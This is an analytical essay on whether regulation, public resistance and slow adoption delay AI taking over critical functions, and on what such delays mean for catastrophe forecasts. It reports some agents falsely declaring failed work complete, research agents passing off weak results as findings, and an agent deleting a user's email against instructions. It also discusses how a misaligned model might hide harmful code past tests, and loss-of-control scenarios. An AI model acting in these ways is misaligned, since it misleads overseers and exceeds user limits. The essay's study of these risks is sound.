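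Waymo, the most careful of the four, now has trouble with regulators too. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that its cars had eight closed-lane incidents on freeways between October 1 and November 6, 2026, and three more on November 9. The next day a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. California barred the company from its freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states. Waymo then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

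This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor. The regulator acted within two days of the latest construction-zone incidents and before anyone got hurt, and a taxi company can't avoid the penalty by serving San Francisco from abroad. The evidence is weaker, though, because CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, in June, for much the same problem, which the company's first remedy evidently didn't solve. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the cars keep encountering situations they have no set response for. California has also been closing gaps in its rules. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that police can now cite a car that has no driver.

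Strict rules have not prevented companies from delegating driving to AI, however. Waymo operates in 15 US cities, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Regulation seems to have discouraged the most reckless competitors without stopping delegation, though progress has been slow. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and its fleet is still only about one in 60,000 of the vehicles on American roads. The case therefore supports expecting a long delay, but it also suggests that regulators will let a system spread once they are satisfied that it is safe.

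### Social media

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media turned out differently. The algorithms that choose what users see are a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more heavily. Market forces arguably did too little to align the companies' interests with the public's, and regulators were slow to act. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and Australia, the first country to bar children under 16 from major social media platforms, did not enforce its ban until December 2025.

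Narayanan and Kapoor explain the contrast mainly by how easily people can trace harm to a product. A company's reputation suffers at once when its driverless car hits someone, but researchers still disagree about whether algorithms contribute to teenage depression. Road safety also benefits from a century of standards, although people did not hold manufacturers responsible for it in the early decades of the automobile. A regulator who can't prove harm almost never imposes a penalty, so the expected penalty in the game stays near zero however large the statutory fine is.

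In several critical functions, as with social media, harm is hard to trace to its cause. Patients, for example, often can't tell that software caused a wrongly denied claim or a missed case of sepsis. If a misaligned system behaved well for years, there would be no harm to trace until it misbehaved.

Regulation could also fail if AI spreads too quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation would be harder if AI spread before officials could intervene, and OpenEvidence spread among American clinicians in less time than a typical safety law takes to pass and take effect.

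### Do governments hold firm?

Regulators can keep penalties high only as long as their governments let them, and governments, like firms, compete with one another. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defense, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give AI more power. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for such a race outside the military, because accidents mostly harm the country that permits them. They compare AI with nuclear technology, where countries raced to build weapons but not unsafe power stations, and public fear of accidents held back the power industry in many places.

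The comparison works for a hospital or a taxi fleet but is less convincing where harm crosses borders, as the fallout from Chernobyl did in 1986. A fault in an AI model that many countries use could spread much faster than that. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home so that its AI industry could win, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

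Hendrycks takes his example from war, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out. He imagines leaders who expect a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, and a 100 percent chance of losing the war if they hold back while the enemy does not. He thinks rational leaders might take the gamble. But delegation wouldn't guarantee victory against an enemy that had delegated too. Suppose it gave each side an even chance as long as the weapons stayed under control. If losing the war costs L and losing control costs C, delegating is worthwhile only when:

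0.1C + 0.9 × 0.5L < L

This simplifies to C < 5.5L. Leaders who believed that losing control could kill everyone should refuse, unless they thought defeat would be nearly as bad. Real leaders might think so, since they could be killed if they lost, and they might also estimate the danger at far less than 10 percent.

In peacetime, the best evidence of governments giving way to competitive pressure is the EU's decision to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, which are 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. Once they apply, a company that breaches them can still owe up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if it moves abroad, as long as it sells in the EU. The delay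 may also have lasting effects, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly.

The European Commission wanted the delay partly to make European companies more competitive, but it also argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The amendment that postponed the duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, which suggests that the EU hadn't given up on regulating AI. If the EU postpones the duties again once the standards exist, the case that competition is weakening its regulation of AI will be much stronger.

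US federal policy has both loosened and tightened control over AI. The Trump administration came to office promising to remove rules that could slow American companies in their race with China, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. But on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

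These interventions suggest that rivalry does not always loosen rules. Export controls exist largely to keep technology from adversaries, so a government that considers AI strategically vital has a reason to restrict it as well as to promote it. The Commerce Department took a leading American company's best products off the market for 19 days during a race with China.

Still, the June order controlled access to models and did not change the rules on using them. A hospital that lost access to one of Anthropic's models could have given the same decisions to another company's model the same day. The objection to the delegation forecast depends mainly on rules about use, such as device approval, professional licenses and the EU's high-risk duties. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think regulators are right to concentrate on use. In 2026 the federal government became stricter about releasing models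 but relaxed some of the rules on using them. The FDA softened its position on software that advises doctors and signaled that it wouldn't interfere with Utah's automated prescriptions.

Controls on models could still slow delegation indirectly. A utility may hesitate to depend on a system that the government can withdraw without warning. It could also choose a model it can download and run itself, which officials would find much harder to recall.

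### Public resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticizes accounts of gradual risk for leaving out people who fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, such as economic power buying political influence, and so depict a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects job losses and surveillance to provoke organized resistance, and notes that many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who may be better able to organize than earlier victims of automation. People whose incomes depend on AI would organize to defend it.

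He also doubts the outcome would be the same everywhere. Europe's job protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the country's economy could change how AI spreads, which makes the "global and permanent" loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe less likely.

The criticism is mostly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. But they say little about strikes, elections or revolts. In the game, such resistance can raise the penalty through new laws or reduce the gain in sales through boycotts, and either could end a race.

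Jedlička's own historical examples are less encouraging for opponents of automation. The Luddites broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, but the machines spread anyway. The farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s had more success, and historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that they delayed the machines' return. Jedlička says that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading.

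Recent American politics gives the objection some support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI. A month later, Illinois prohibited AI from making therapy decisions. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation, and won a contract that bars fully automated equipment until 2030. Ports are a critical function, and the union's contract imposes the kind of long delay that the objection predicts.

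Other opponents have lost. With the Teamsters union's support, California's legislature twice passed bills to require a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. ABC7 News reports that the state has now approved testing of such trucks. The industry's representatives say the trucks can run almost around the clock because, unlike human drivers, they need no rest breaks. Utah expanded its medical AI pilots despite its licensing board's objections. AI industry investors and executives have also organized, as Jedlička would expect, launching a political fund of more than $100 million in August 2025 to support candidates who favor lighter regulation.

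Opposition has been strongest where AI visibly replaces workers, such as dockworkers and truck drivers. Effective delegation provokes much less opposition because the doctor or pharmacist keeps her job and formal authority. A union would find it much easier to organize a strike over cranes without operators than over pharmacists who approve an AI system's doses too quickly.

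## Adoption where few rules apply

Unions, licensing boards and safety regulators slow AI adoption mostly in places such as ports, courts and hospitals. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think these places are a poor guide to the speed of adoption, because the most aggressive adopters will set it. They argue that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, the government and the military.

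One of their examples is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025, after an untested update, it began calling itself "MechaHitler". X withdrew it briefly, then restored it, and millions of people continued to trust its answers. By contrast, they write, even the most aggressive hospital "is still a hospital, and probably pretty careful". They accept that some organizations will hold out for as long as they can, but they don't think this matters much, because a government archive may still avoid computers but answer to a politician who won office by being good at Twitter.

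The argument is convincing about influence, but it leaves a gap in the case for catastrophe. An aggressive adopter can speed up adoption only in the functions it controls, and X's carelessness with a chatbot doesn't put AI in a control room. Alexander and his colleagues close the gap with superintelligence. They expect AI companies to automate their own research, build far more capable systems, and use them to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. A risk argument that doesn't rely on superintelligence must instead show that AI companies and government offices perform critical functions themselves, or that AI can spread from them into critical functions elsewhere. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that the barriers are higher in industry, especially where firms would have to build robots and refit factories.

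Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay, so rapid adoption there would not contradict their forecast.

### Software

Software development is the clearest case of fast delegation. Programmers need no license, and in most industries no agency inspects code before a company runs it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code before February 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. In an amended filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Anthropic put the share above 90 percent for September 2026 and said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), summarizes the filing.

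This is far faster than any historical case. Assuming the share was 3 percent in February 2025, a logistic curve through that point and 80 percent in May 2026, with a ceiling of 100 percent, rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 14 months. Electric drive took 31 years, but that figure covers all of American manufacturing, whereas Anthropic is a single company adopting a tool it makes.

The May figure counts lines of code that Anthropic merged into its production software and could attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative, because its records have gaps and because some of the remaining lines were generated automatically by other programs. The company's leaders had already been estimating 90 percent or more by including scripts and experimental code, so part of the rise since May may come from a broader definition. Counting lines also ignores their importance, so a thousand lines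 of routine tests add more to the total than one line that sets a safety limit.

Claude can write nearly all the code without making all the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. An engineer might ask for a faster way to store customer records and let Claude choose what the program does when two records conflict.

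Engineers are supposed to catch bad choices when they review the code, but the volume makes careful review hard. If a colleague needed ten minutes in 2024 to read what one engineer produced in a day, reading 45 times as much with the same care would take seven and a half hours. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer, also based on Claude, now reads every proposed change. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. That is useful, since the company's own engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would have missed most of them too.

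Other companies are moving in the same direction from a lower level. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code, according to the AI Futures Project. GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, recorded about a billion code changes in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. These figures don't measure how much of the code anyone read or how much runs anything critical.

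### AI research

AI companies are also delegating research, which is harder to check than code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised it. About 90 percent of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude did large parts under close human direction. Roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August, so supervision can't mean that a person watches each one.

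METR, the evaluation group, spent 11 weeks checking how much AI was speeding up this work. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning.

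Output has risen much less than the volume of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much each researcher's total output had risen, given the second quarter's eightfold increase in code. All of his models implied that output had more than doubled, assuming the quality of the code hadn't changed. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people still have to make the important research decisions. The study is part of the researchers' CRUX project, which tests agents on long, messy tasks that a computer can't grade. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. They then gave each team's research question to an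 agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for using Anthropic's models, additional computing power and full access to the web. Each team, which had spent months on its question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

Both of the agents' papers were rejected, one with a score of 2 out of 6 and the other with 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed approaches much like the human researchers' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. They asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times and never got a recommendation to accept. They usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents stopped with time left and more than half of the credits unspent.

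Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI system had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. The result supports a position Kapoor and Narayanan have taken publicly, although they released the reviews so that others could check them. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's programming tool, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan to repeat the test. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the two models leading Epoch's capabilities index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, still fell short of Epoch's standard for employees when it tried them on its staff's tasks.

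The CRUX result is compatible with Anthropic's 26 percent. At Anthropic, people choose the problems, know what a good answer looks like, and can discard a bad one, while the CRUX agents had to do all of this themselves. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If this is right, companies have good reason to keep researchers in charge of choosing directions, even as they hand most of the other work to AI.

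The study also suggests that supervisors can't rely on an agent's own account of its work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment with ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A supervisor who oversees dozens of agents and reads only their closing messages would accept most of the failures.

AI research can reasonably count as a critical function. If an AI system introduces a flaw while helping to train its successor, every hospital, bank and utility that uses the successor gets the same flaw. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors. Anthropic would still test a new model before releasing it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk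 from its July models was low, but METR also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Few rules apply to AI developers' internal use of their own models. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, but they don't need permission for it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work companies automate. They propose directly measuring whether oversight keeps pace with AI research.

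### Government offices

Individual cases show more than usage surveys do about what officials hand over to AI. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's model Gemini. According to notes from a staff meeting, the general counsel said the department didn't need perfect rules, only ones that were "good enough". A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The department had reportedly already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it hadn't yet published.

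This department writes the safety rules for aircraft, pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. It must normally publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and defend the result in court if someone sues, so a bad draft must pass several checks before it can do harm. These checks are better at catching errors in what a draft contains than at catching omissions. If Gemini leaves an unusual type of valve out of a pipeline rule, someone outside the department has to notice that it is missing. According to the normal-technology view, safety regulation will slow AI down in critical sectors, but this department is using AI to help write that regulation.

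Officials have also used AI to help decide individual cases. In 2025, ProPublica obtained the code of a program that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had used to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals. The program used a language model to assess, from the opening pages of each contract, whether the department could do without that contract. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only $35,000. The department said its staff reviewed the recommendations before canceling anything. To review them properly, staff would have needed to know what each contract was for, but the program was meant to save them from reading the contracts.

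Federal guidance from April 2025 does require agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to keep people overseeing it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An official who regards the output as just one input can decide that the guidance doesn't apply, even if she follows the output every time. The guidance therefore covers decisions formally delegated to AI better than decisions delegated only in practice. The FDA's exemption for software that advises doctors leaves a similar gap.

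These cases show that AI has been used for important work, but not how much of that work involves it. The contract review lasted weeks and involved one department, and nobody publishes the share of rules or benefit decisions for which officials accept an AI draft unchanged.

### Personal agents

A personal agent acts for its user through the user's own accounts. One example is OpenClaw, the free program Kirgis and colleagues used for most of their tests. It connects a language model to a computer and, if the user wishes, to email, calendars and messaging services. More than 100,000 people bookmarked it on GitHub within about three months of its release in November 2025. Some of them may never have used it, and nobody has an exact count of users because the program runs on people's own machines.

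The user decides how much authority the agent gets. OpenAI designed its ChatGPT agent, added in July 2025, to ask before making a purchase and to require the user's attention while it sends email. OpenClaw users can remove nearly all such limits, and an instruction to the model is a weak substitute. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm first. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

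Nobody approves such an arrangement in advance, and a person can set one up in an evening. Most of what these agents do is far from critical. A mistaken purchase can be returned, and even a deleted inbox harms only its owner and her correspondents. Permissions matter more when an agent is used at work or its actions affect the public. In CRUX's first experiment, described in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, an agent's task was to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which involves signing the app as its developer. An agent with the same kind of access at a software supplier could send an update to the supplier's customers.

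### How AI reaches regulated sectors

An AI model could write the software for a power grid without running the grid. Ordinary control software follows fixed rules, so engineers can test it before installing it. They can also restore the previous version if it fails. A model that had no further access after writing the software couldn't respond to a storm or a new order from the operators. To cause a blackout on purpose, it would have to hide a harmful instruction in the code, get it past the tests, and anticipate the conditions that should trigger it. A misaligned model would need considerable skill at planning and concealment to do this at many utilities.

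Software can contribute to a serious accident without being given control. On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any sign to the operators. For more than an hour they didn't realize that their lines were failing, and the blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The software hadn't switched any lines, and the operators kept full authority over the grid, but they relied on the alarms to know when to act.

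People wrote that program, so the blackout doesn't show that AI would have done worse. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own. But if a company produces many times as many lines of the same quality, it will have more errors in total. Suppliers that use the same model may also make the same mistake. If ten suppliers each had an independent 1 percent chance of misreading a technical standard in some particular way, the chance that all ten would do so would be negligible. If all ten accepted the same model's reading, the chance could be close to 1 percent.

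Software suppliers can bring such an error into regulated sectors without a regulator checking it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines canceled thousands of flights. Both sectors are heavily regulated, but no medical or aviation regulator had to approve an update to office security software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. A flaw in AI-written code could spread the same way.

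The rules for grid software have a similar gap. North American reliability standards require the operators of important grid systems to check that software comes from its supplier and that nobody has altered it. They don't require a person to have written or even read it. Aviation rules are much stricter. A manufacturer of flight software has to trace each requirement to the code and show that its tests exercise that code, whoever or whatever wrote it. AI can speed up the coding, but the evidence that regulators demand stays the same, at least until manufacturers also let AI design the tests and judge the results.

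AI can also enter critical functions through office tools. Staff at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California, use generative AI to search millions of pages of technical documents. The plant's owner introduced it to find information, not to operate the reactors, and a search tool doesn't need the approval that reactor protection equipment does. Suppose an engineer asks such a tool how long a pump may stay out of service. If the answer omits an exception and she doesn't open the original document, the tool's output effectively determines how long the pump stays out. A wrong answer is unlikely to cause a disaster by itself, because the plant's automatic protection would still shut down the reactor in an emergency.

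AI can therefore influence critical functions long before anyone authorizes it to run them. Testing, protective equipment and operators who can still overrule the software limit that influence, so an accident that hits many organizations at once is more plausible than lasting control by a misaligned system. Recovery from such an accident depends on people who understand the software. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

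### Rules made after the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect lightly regulated domains to stay that way. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that when people find new high-stakes uses for AI, "we can and must regulate them". Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, after which US regulators introduced new circuit breakers.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Regulators found that a program had been selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures for one investor, at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. On June 10, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule that paused trading for five minutes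 in any large company's stock that moved 10 percent in five minutes.

This is a good example of fast regulation, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The harm was immediately obvious, and exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades. The commission already had authority over the exchanges, and it could model the rule on the market-wide circuit breakers that the United States introduced after the crash of 1987. The new rule also allowed automated trading to continue. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital made unwanted trades for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $440 million. Rules introduced after harm can make delegation safer, but they are weak evidence that humans will keep performing critical functions, because the delegation has already happened.

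Whether such rules come in time depends mostly on how often small accidents give warning of large ones. Suppose warning accidents happen at random w times a year on average and catastrophes c times a year, that the first warning leads to a rule after T years, and that the rule then prevents all catastrophes. If the two kinds of event are independent, the probability that a catastrophe comes before the rule is:

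P = 1 − (w / (w + c)) × e^(−cT)

Let c be one catastrophe per century. If a warning comes every two years on average and regulators need five weeks to act on it, the probability that a catastrophe happens before they have acted is about 2 percent. If they need 14 years, which is how long Congress took to replace its weak steamboat law with an effective one, the probability rises to 15 percent. If a warning comes only once in 50 years, the probability is about 33 percent even when regulators act in five weeks, because a catastrophe may well come before the first warning.

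Some of the domains above should produce plenty of warnings. Personal agents delete inboxes, and faulty updates crash computers, usually with an obvious cause. Warnings are less likely if a model fails only in rare conditions, or if its flaws look like mistakes by the engineers who installed its code. AI research is the most worrying case, because a flaw could pass into later models before anyone recognized it in the first. A rule against using the original model wouldn't repair its successors, and nobody could recall any copies that users had downloaded.

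A late rule can also be impossible to follow quickly. If a utility has let its own programmers go, an order to have people check all of its control software will take years to carry out, even if the regulator issues it promptly. The Flash Crash ended as soon as it did partly because an automatic safeguard was already in place. At 2:45 that afternoon, it halted trading in the futures at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed.

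## What a delay would change in the catastrophe argument

If the objection is right about timing, and people rather than AI keep performing critical functions in hospitals, courts and control rooms for decades, the predicted date of catastrophe would have to be later. The predicted probability might also have to be lower, depending on what happens during the delay.

### Dates from published forecasts

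People widely delegate a function at the date when AI becomes able to perform it, plus the diffusion lag L:

T(delegation) = T(capability) + L

Because adoption follows an S-shaped curve, T(delegation) stands for a point partway up the curve and not for a single moment of handover.

*My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives his own estimates of when AGI will arrive. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May poll of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). The panel's stricter definition required AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times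 the cost of human labor. The table adds lags of 5 and 25 years to both sets of dates.

| Forecast for AGI | Capability | With a 5-year lag | With a 25-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 25% chance | 2027 | 2032 | 2052 |
| Alexander, 50% chance | 2034 | 2039 | 2059 |
| Alexander, 75% chance | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Experts, 25% chance | 2039 | 2044 | 2064 |
| Experts, 50% chance | 2050 | 2055 | 2075 |
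| Experts, 75% chance | 2065 | 2070 | 2090 |

The superforecasters' median was 2047. The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance, so the experts' figures imply only about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

Disagreement about when capability will arrive matters almost as much as disagreement about the lag. Lengthening the lag from 5 to 25 years delays all the dates by 20 years, and switching from Alexander's median to the experts' delays them by 16. If "a few decades" means 30 years, the delegation forecast runs to about 2056. Alexander's median plus a 25-year lag falls three years after that, and the experts' median plus a 5-year lag falls just before it. A long lag therefore refutes the forecast only if capability also arrives fairly late.

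Alexander's estimate of the lag lies between the two in the table. He gives a 50 percent chance that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs within 10 years of being able to do 90 percent of them, and a 25 percent chance that this will take less than 3 years. If the lag exceeds 10 years, he thinks regulation will almost certainly be the reason. He also expects AI to win approval in regulated fields by succeeding in unregulated ones first.

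Many critical functions don't require AGI. Software can plan the switching of power lines without being able to practice law, so T(capability) for that function may come well before any date in the table. But control rooms will probably adopt AI later than the average office. Narayanan and Kapoor would also put the capability dates later. In their joint statement with the forecasters of rapid change, published by Asterisk, they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Part of the delay they predict therefore comes from missing capabilities, not slow adoption.

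### What waiting does to the risk

Let d be the probability that people ever delegate critical functions widely, and r the probability that this then leads to catastrophe. The total risk is:

R = d × r

The formula contains no date, so a delay reduces R only if something during the delay reduces d or r. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is 90 percent, r is 10 percent, and delegation comes 25 years later than it otherwise would.

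| What happens during the 25 years | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 9% |
| Better oversight lowers r by 3% a year | 4.2% |
| More capable systems raise r by 3% a year | 18.8% |
| Both of these | 8.8% |
| Lasting limits reduce d to 30% | 3% |

Forecasts that end at a fixed date can make a delay in the risk look like a lasting reduction. If wide delegation brings a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, delegating in 2039 gives a risk of 11.5 percent by 2100, and delegating in 2059 gives 7.9 percent. But over the first 61 years of delegation, the risk is 11.5 percent in both cases. The 20 safer years are still worth having, because people live through them. Alexander makes a similar point about an international pause in AI development, which he thinks would mostly postpone the danger: "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay."

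Sienicki and Sienicki describe the contest between the second and third rows of the table as a gap between the capabilities of AI and society's capacity to control it:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap, G, widens whenever capability grows faster than control, though a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin of safety. Nobody can calculate G, because neither capability nor control has an agreed unit, but the formula shows that a critic has to argue that control will catch up while organizations delay adoption.

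A delay might make catastrophe less likely. Alexander thinks that a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would make catastrophe 20 percentage points less likely than a mediocre, rushed team would. Slow adoption by hospitals gives researchers some of that time. But AI companies may not use the time for safety work, and they can keep building more capable models throughout.

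Slow adoption can also reduce the number of warnings society gets. Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that an AI-related disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks did before the point of no return, when people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. One reason he isn't more confident is that people will probably be slow to put AI in charge of dangerous systems. Erratic early models would then have few chances to cause an alarming accident, and a superintelligence might appear in a laboratory before one happened. A very long lag could therefore move the danger from ordinary systems to superintelligence, which the catastrophe argument discussed here was not supposed to depend on.

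The AI Futures Project adds that even a distant risk justifies some preparation now. Its examples are climate change, antibiotic resistance, the US federal debt and expensive housing, which would all be easier to handle if people had started working on them decades earlier. The group accepts that preparation is less valuable when a danger is further away and harder to foresee, but thinks it still has some value.

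### Old systems or new ones

The effect of a lag also depends on what people are waiting for. If every version of a model must wait for approval (a "version lag"), the systems in use are always old and well tested. If a sector excludes AI altogether and later opens (a "closure lag"), it can go straight to the newest and most capable systems. Neither Alexander nor Narayanan and Kapoor draw this distinction, but it largely determines whether a delay makes delegation safer.

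Suppose AI becomes able to run a control room in 2034 and utilities start to use it in 2059. Under a version lag, they install the 2034 model after 25 years of study. Under a closure lag, they install the 2059 model, which may have existed for only a few months, though the date of delegation is the same. Alexander gives a 75 percent chance that, within 10 years of AGI, AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields. On his figures, utilities would very probably install such a system after a 25-year closure. His median for this step is four years, so even after a five-year closure the chance would be slightly better than even.

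A version lag also gives inspectors an advantage. In 2059 they could examine the 2034 model with tools built on AI 25 years more advanced. After a closure, they would have to examine the newest model with tools built on AI no more advanced than the model itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor give an extreme example of a version lag in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compiled about 50 applications of machine learning that predict people's behavior or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as estimating a child's risk of maltreatment. Most relied on regression and a few hand-picked variables. More complex methods were rare, and none used transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern chatbots. The AI Futures Project regards such tools as left over from the 2010s and thinks people have bypassed them by using chatbots. Such workarounds are a weakness of version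 lags, because the further the approved system falls behind, the more tempted a doctor is to consult the latest model on her phone.

Most of the obstacles critics cite don't produce a pure version lag. Device approval and flight software certification do delay each product. But licensing laws barred software from prescribing at all, and when Utah waived them, it admitted a chatbot with no record of prescribing alone. The dockworkers' contract will expire in 2030. Slow reorganization also works more like a ban, since a factory that changed to electric drive in 1925 could buy a 1925 motor. This was harmless with motors because newer ones were no harder to understand than old ones.

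A sector that opens to AI can hand over functions gradually. Utah required doctors to review the first prescriptions, and a utility could begin with a single substation. A sector that stayed closed to AI and then ran a long trial would get much of the benefit of a version lag, provided the trial could reveal the problems that matter.

### What trials in minor work can reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to routinely try systems in minor work first. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so they think a system that takes commands too literally would never be given access to a power grid.

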